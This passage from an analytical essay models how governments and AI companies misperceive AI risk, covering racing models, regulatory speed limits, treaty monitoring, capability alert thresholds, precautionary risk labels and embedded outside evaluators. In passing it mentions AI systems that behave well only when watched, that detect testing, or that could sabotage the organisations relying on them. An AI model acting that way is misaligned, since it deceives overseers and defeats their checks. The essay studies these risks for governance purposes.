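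*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a lagging one, each choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends largely on how much harm they think a catastrophe would do. Each country has a threshold above which that harm outweighs what it expects to gain from racing, and the threshold depends on how far ahead the leader is. If both think the harm is above their thresholds, both can hold back out of self-interest. If both think it is below, they race, an outcome the paper calls Preemption. In between, the leader may pause while the laggard races.

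The true cost could be above both thresholds while both governments believe it is below them. They would then race even though a pause would be better for each of them. Informing one government may not be enough, because if only the leader learned the true cost, it might pause alone.

### Regulators who start out ignorant and learn

In a learning model, a regulator can start without knowing how dangerous a technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes two ways of finding out. People learn by doing when they expand the technology's use or develop it further and see what happens, which may mean irreversibly scaling up something dangerous. They learn by waiting when evidence accumulates without any expansion, which delays the benefits.

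*Dark Speculation* classes Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as a model of learning by waiting. It says the paper finds that people should adopt a technology more slowly when a disaster would do more damage, but treats the size of the damage as known or possible to estimate. A regulator who estimates the damage at a tenth of its true size would therefore let people adopt the technology too quickly, and nothing in the model would correct the estimate.

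The economist Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who wrote the ceiling model) wrote *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), which Koh and Sanguanmoo class as learning by doing. If evidence comes only from use, a ban also stops the learning. This is a good reason to allow some use of a system whose failures are small and visible, but a poor one if the system behaves well whenever people are watching, because more use then reassures people more and widens the perception gap.

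Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. In their model a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody can lower its level once a company has raised it. The company may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm or gain more from success than society does. The regulator sets a speed limit, a maximum level for each period, and revises it as evidence comes in.

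They prove that this speed limit gives the best possible guarantee across all the ways the company might learn. The guarantee is that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator steered the technology itself using only what the regulator knows. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, society does at least as well as if it had gone up to the limit. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

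This result is relevant to the perception gap because it applies to a regulator who knows much less than the company, but only if the regulator reads its own evidence correctly. In the model, the regulator and the company start with the same beliefs, and tests cannot be biased.

Take a technology that brings society a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad. If the true chance that it is bad is 20 percent, the expected result of expanding it is

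0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2

and the regulator should wait. A regulator whose misleading tests suggest a 5 percent chance calculates an expected gain of 0.45 and raises the limit. The guarantee then promises only that society will do as well as it would under a regulator who makes this mistake.

The regulator in the model also sees what level the technology has reached, because otherwise it couldn't enforce the limit. But a company could exceed the limit with systems it deploys internally while its public products stayed below it. Learning by doing would then happen inside the company, and the regulator would learn only what the company told it.

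Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, and for new information that changes how people interpret earlier signs. For example, a clean test result from January looks less reassuring if researchers discover in June that the system could tell it was being tested. The speed limit can adapt to that discovery, but the company may already have reached a level that nobody can reverse.

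### Regulators who overestimate the danger

*Dark Speculation* includes a case in which perceived risk is too high. The paper proposes that an agency write detailed stories of possible AI disasters, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine these estimates into an overall expected loss. If that loss crossed a red line, a regulator would prohibit or delay the technology.

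The paper calls its case of overestimation "hyperanxiety". The underwriters exaggerate one frightening scenario so much that it alone pushes their overall estimate across the red line. This can happen more easily early on, because each new scenario counts for less as scenarios accumulate.

For example, a regulator might set its red line at an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The first four scenarios average $8 billion. The fifth should also be $8 billion, but the underwriters put it at $20 billion, which raises the average to $10.4 billion and triggers a ban. If they had made the same mistake on the twentieth scenario, the average would have been only $8.6 billion. In the first case, two more $8 billion scenarios would bring the average back below the line, but the ban might stay in place.

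*Dark Speculation* proposes keeping the storytellers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can treat a vivid story sceptically. This helps if the underwriters are calmer than the storytellers, but it won't help much if both groups have read the same alarming reports. The paper offers a mathematical argument for the separation but no data on how real underwriters would judge AI catastrophes.

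The same framework covers people who see too little. An analyst who relies on past events and doesn't systematically work through imagined ones will think of only some of the disasters that haven't happened yet. If the analyst would notice 30 percent of them, the overall estimate leaves out 70 percent of the expected loss from these disasters. The analyst underestimates how often disasters happen, but may correctly judge the loss from any particular one.

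Analysts who use the full process still miss dangers that nobody has imagined, and the paper warns that the exercise could make them overconfident that they have missed little. A regulator could therefore overestimate the risk from a well-known bioweapon scenario and leave out three other scenarios. The regulator's estimate of total risk would be too high or too low depending on which error was larger, so a forecaster can't treat public alarm about one disaster as proof that overall perceived risk is too high.

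### Perception written as a story

The plot of the scenario *AI 2027* depends on who knows what, though the scenario has no equation for perceived risk. Its fictional company keeps its strongest systems to itself, and news of them spreads slowly through the government. The public learns about the most dangerous one through a leak to a newspaper. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the people in charge slow down and one in which they keep racing.

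Both endings follow the same leak, so in this story closing the perception gap makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it. A story can describe this more vividly than an equation can, including how officials argue after reading the same memo. But it gives only one set of dates, so a reader can't move the leak three months earlier and see whether the ending changes, as a modeller could by adjusting a reporting delay.

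The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leave out intervention by the UK government. This suits planners, who can take a scenario and ask what a particular policy would change. The scenarios also assume nothing about what British ministers perceive, because ministers' beliefs can't affect the outcome. Using one of these scenarios as a forecast would mean assuming that the UK government doesn't react, however alarming events become.

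A forecaster can use scenarios without government action as a baseline for the danger, and can use the dates in a story like *AI 2027* to choose a first disclosure lag to try, though that lag would still be a guess.

### Watching a rival instead of the danger

The closest thing to an explicit noisy observer among these models appears in a paper about treaties. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that have agreed to pause AI development while continuing safety research. Either might secretly break the agreement. Monitoring produces a finding at a random time, at an average rate of m findings a month, and the finding is useful only if it arrives while the other country can still respond. If that window lasts w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is

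1 − exp(−m × w)

Monitoring costs money, so each country will pay for only a limited amount. In Gan's baseline, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. Both countries are willing to pay for monitoring that would give a 49 percent chance of timely detection at the start of the pause, so an agreement is possible.

The window shrinks during the pause because growing computing power could let a country that cheats catch up faster. It falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. By then, both countries will pay for at most a 27 percent chance of timely detection. The agreement stops being supportable after 18.9 months.

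Reporting delays are easy to add to this model because they shorten the window. If officials needed two months to confirm a finding and respond, the agreement would stop being supportable just before the end of its first year. Gan allows for missed violations but treats every finding as true. With false alarms, a country might restart development in response to cheating that never happened.

The model also assumes that both governments know how likely a catastrophe is. The baseline puts the probability at 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. If the governments believed each probability was half as large, cooperation would look less valuable and cheating more tempting. They would then need a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating in time but would be willing to pay for only a 37 percent chance, so they wouldn't reach an agreement, even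 with perfectly honest inspectors.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, relies on this kind of monitoring. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the baseline agreement can hold. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, so Plan A would need several such improvements, or payoffs quite different from the paper's illustrative ones.

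Inspectors who count chips can discover that a rival has broken an agreement, but they can't tell from the count how dangerous either country's systems are. In the epidemic models, people react to deaths, which reflect infections from weeks earlier. None of the AI models and scenarios compared here gives decision-makers a delayed or noisy measurement of the danger itself, though this is a small selection and other AI forecasts may include one.

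## Acting earlier to allow for a known gap

A decision-maker who knows that they see danger late could correct for it by acting at a lower level of perceived danger. In the worked case with biased tests, late reports and slow adjustment, the government perceived 17 percent of the true hazard and acted about ten months late. Had it known this percentage, it could have lowered its trigger from 0.1 percent a month to 0.017 percent and acted on time.

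If real decision-makers act earlier to allow for the perception gap, a model that gives them a fixed trigger overstates the harm from that gap. They can also take precautions without waiting for proof of danger, or improve their information about it.

### Alert thresholds

AI companies mostly base their triggers on ability, which is easier to test than risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has decided in advance that a model needs extra safeguards. If a company only notices a model's ability once it reaches this threshold, it has no time to prepare, so some companies set a lower alert threshold.

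Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches an alert threshold may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. Developers need this buffer because they can't run tests constantly. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers measure the buffer in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

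The buffer has to cover the worst case, in which a model scores just below the alert threshold and nobody tests again until the next scheduled date. If ability doubles every d months and tests are τ months apart, ability grows between tests by a factor of

m = 2^(τ/d)

The alert threshold should therefore be no higher than the dangerous level divided by m. With a doubling time of four months and six months between tests, m is about 2.8, so the alert should go off at 35 percent of the dangerous level.

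| Time between tests | Ability doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 64 | 8 | 2.8 |

The margin makes the company act early. With six months between tests, it would start precautions three months before they were needed, on average. Monthly tests would cut this to about two weeks, so more frequent testing improves safety and also reduces the time spent on precautions that aren't yet needed.

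Other delays increase the margin needed. If safeguards take two months to install, the margin has to cover eight months of growth, a factor of 4. If the tests also bring out only half of a model's ability, the alert should go off at a measured score of one eighth of the dangerous level.

A company can also misjudge the speed of progress. Suppose it plans for ability to double every four months, but ability doubles every two. A model that tested just below the alert level would become dangerous after three months, and by the next test its ability would be 2.8 times the dangerous level.

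Measuring the interval between tests in effective compute gives some protection against this. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a sixfold increase would take about ten months. If growth sped up to 81-fold a year, the same increase would take about five months, so the company would automatically test twice as often.

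Even a well-timed test can miss an ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this by placing danger on a single scale and taking the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have detected a level the system passed z doublings ago is

1 − exp(−r × z)

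where r is their sensitivity. If r is 1 per doubling, the chance is zero at the moment the system reaches a level, 63 percent one doubling later and 95 percent after three doublings. An alert threshold would therefore have to be three doublings below the dangerous level, at an eighth of it, to have a 95 percent chance of going off in time.

That calculation assumes tests exist at the lower levels too. Without them, the estimate doesn't change while the system passes the alert threshold unnoticed. The model also assumes tests never give false positives, so it can show the benefit of a lower trigger but not the harm from false alarms.

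When an alert goes off, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the change is justified or the company has just become used to the warning.

### How well companies justify their margins

A company needs a clear definition of the dangerous level to set a margin, and few have published one. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

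Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical risk thresholds. Most used vague terms such as "meaningful uplift", which have no numerical value, so a company cannot calculate 35 percent of them. No company stated both the probability and the severity of the risk it would accept, and none showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk within acceptable limits.

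Seven companies also scored 10 percent or less on specifying how often they would test. Anthropic received full marks because it specified intervals in both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 percent for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance.

Even a numerical threshold can build in a delay. One of OpenAI's thresholds is met when a generation's worth of AI progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. If "several" means three, AI would make as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, but it can apply as soon as the company expects the doubling.

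Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since updated their policies. But in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues still found that companies set thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

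### Precautions without proof

Even with a lower trigger, a company acts only after a test shows some sign of a dangerous ability. The company can instead take precautions until it has good evidence that the model lacks that ability.

OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex for cyberattacks in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not "rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level.

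According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They found that Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. One company may therefore automatically take a precaution that another never considers.

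Reversing the burden of proof also gives companies a reason to test well. Weak tests suit a company that restricts only models proved dangerous, because they detect less danger. But if the company restricts any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, a clean result on a weak test may not lower the estimate enough. In the earlier example of a tester who began at 50 percent, a clean result lowered the estimate to 9 percent with a good test and 33 percent with a poor one, so only the company with the better test could release its model without extra safeguards.

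Anthropic recommends something similar for AI systems that could sabotage the companies or governments that rely on them. It wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems won't do this, and says they may need to make it as soon as the risk is "merely plausible". Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

A precautionary label can become routine, though. If companies treat nearly every new model as High risk, officials can no longer use the label to identify the most dangerous ones. The label also does little good if the safeguards attached to it are weak. And the company usually decides what it can rule out, so a company that is too confident in its tests will see no need for precautions.

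### Missed dangers and false alarms

Anyone who acts on a possibility will sometimes be wrong. To compare a strict trigger with a lower one, suppose in an invented example that companies build 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Outcome | Strict trigger | Lower trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Danger caught: precautions on a dangerous model | 5 | 9 |
| Missed danger: no precautions on a dangerous model | 5 | 1 |
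| False alarm: precautions on a harmless model | 2 | 27 |
| Correct all-clear: no precautions on a harmless model | 88 | 63 |

The lower trigger catches four more dangerous models but requires precautions on 29 more models in total. It is worth using if a missed danger does more than about seven times as much harm as the precautions on one model cost. More generally, if precautions cost C and would prevent harm H from a dangerous model, they are worth taking when the probability of danger is above

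C/H

Precautions that cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm are worth taking if the chance of that harm is above 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills millions of people, that threshold could be far lower.

That reasoning can justify almost any restriction if H is large enough, so the downsides of false alarms need attention too. Under the lower trigger, three-quarters of the alarms are false, and people may stop taking them seriously. A harmless model could also have helped doctors or programmers during the months the company held it back.

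Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Lowering the trigger for action reduces the risk of acting too late but raises the risk of acting too early, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

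The dilemma is less severe when early measures impose little burden and are easy to reverse. If an early measure is a tenth as burdensome and prevents the same harm, it is worth taking when the harm is a tenth as likely. A company could respond to an alert with extra tests and closer monitoring, and delay a release only if the evidence gets stronger. These measures prevent less harm than a halt, but they give the company time to find out whether a halt is necessary.

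Some companies have begun to scale their responses this way. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its critical capability levels, with precautions proportionate to the smaller risk. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI that automates research, with less demanding safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to reversing the burden of proof, because they place it on people who want restrictive policies. Their view is more persuasive for a law that binds everyone than for a company's decision about its own model, because the company knows more about the model than anyone else and can run the missing tests.

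### Outside evaluators

Better information can reduce missed dangers and false alarms at the same time, and auditing is one way to get it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts use confidential information to check companies' claims about safety and security, including claims about systems that only staff use.

They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and depend less on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The researchers also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to expire automatically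 when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does such work, but the attack did happen during an internal test.

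In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for this work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

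The arrangement with METR looks more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. This is a direct attempt to narrow a perception gap, starting with the evaluators' rather than the public's.

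OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and one of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties.

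On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says the programme fulfils the company's commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise.

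Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or money, or if decision-makers give their findings little weight. Evaluators also need to be free to publish, but in the review by Stelling and colleagues, none of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. METR's published assessments of Anthropic will be an early test of that freedom, especially if they contain bad news.

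Even if evaluators found the whole hazard and reported it to the government at once, they would solve only part of the problem. In the worked case, the risk already run when controls came in would fall from 3.3 percent to 1.2 percent, but the government would still act four months late because it would take just as long to absorb the reports.

### When the correction works

A decision-maker doesn't need to know the size of the gap exactly. Let s be the share of the true hazard that a government perceives and ŝ the share it believes it perceives. If it lowers its trigger to allow for ŝ, it will act late by

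d × log₂(ŝ/s)

months, where d is the doubling time of the hazard. A government that takes its reports at face value has an ŝ of 1, which gives the ten-month delay of the worked case.

Suppose the government assumes that it perceives 17 percent of the hazard but perceives only 9 percent, because its tests are worse than it thinks. It acts four months late, when there is a 1.2 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened, compared with 6.4 percent if it had made no correction. If the tests are twice as good as it thinks, it acts four months early. A rough estimate of the gap therefore removes most of the harm. A regulator could likewise lower a monthly hazard ceiling if it knew that its assessors saw too little.

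The correction fails when s is close to zero, because no trigger is low enough to catch a danger that tests miss entirely or a model that nobody outside the company knows about. It also goes out of date if tests start to reveal a smaller share of the hazard and the government doesn't revise its estimate.

Another limit is that nobody can estimate the hazard precisely enough to tell when it reaches a trigger of 0.017 percent a month, a chance of about 1 in 6,000. In practice the correction has to use something people can measure, such as the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete. A forecaster then has to judge how well that measure tracks the danger.

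The decision-maker must also be willing to act on the possibility that the danger is greater than reported. When a corrected trigger goes off, the reports still show a danger well below the level that would normally justify action. A company can take precautions with its own model anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra. A legislature would have to justify the cost of precautions to voters and companies who can read the same reports and see little to worry about.

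A forecaster can therefore give each decision-maker in a model a different ŝ. ŝ might be close to the true share for a company that tests often and listens to its embedded evaluators, and it should be 1 for a legislature that waits for proof.
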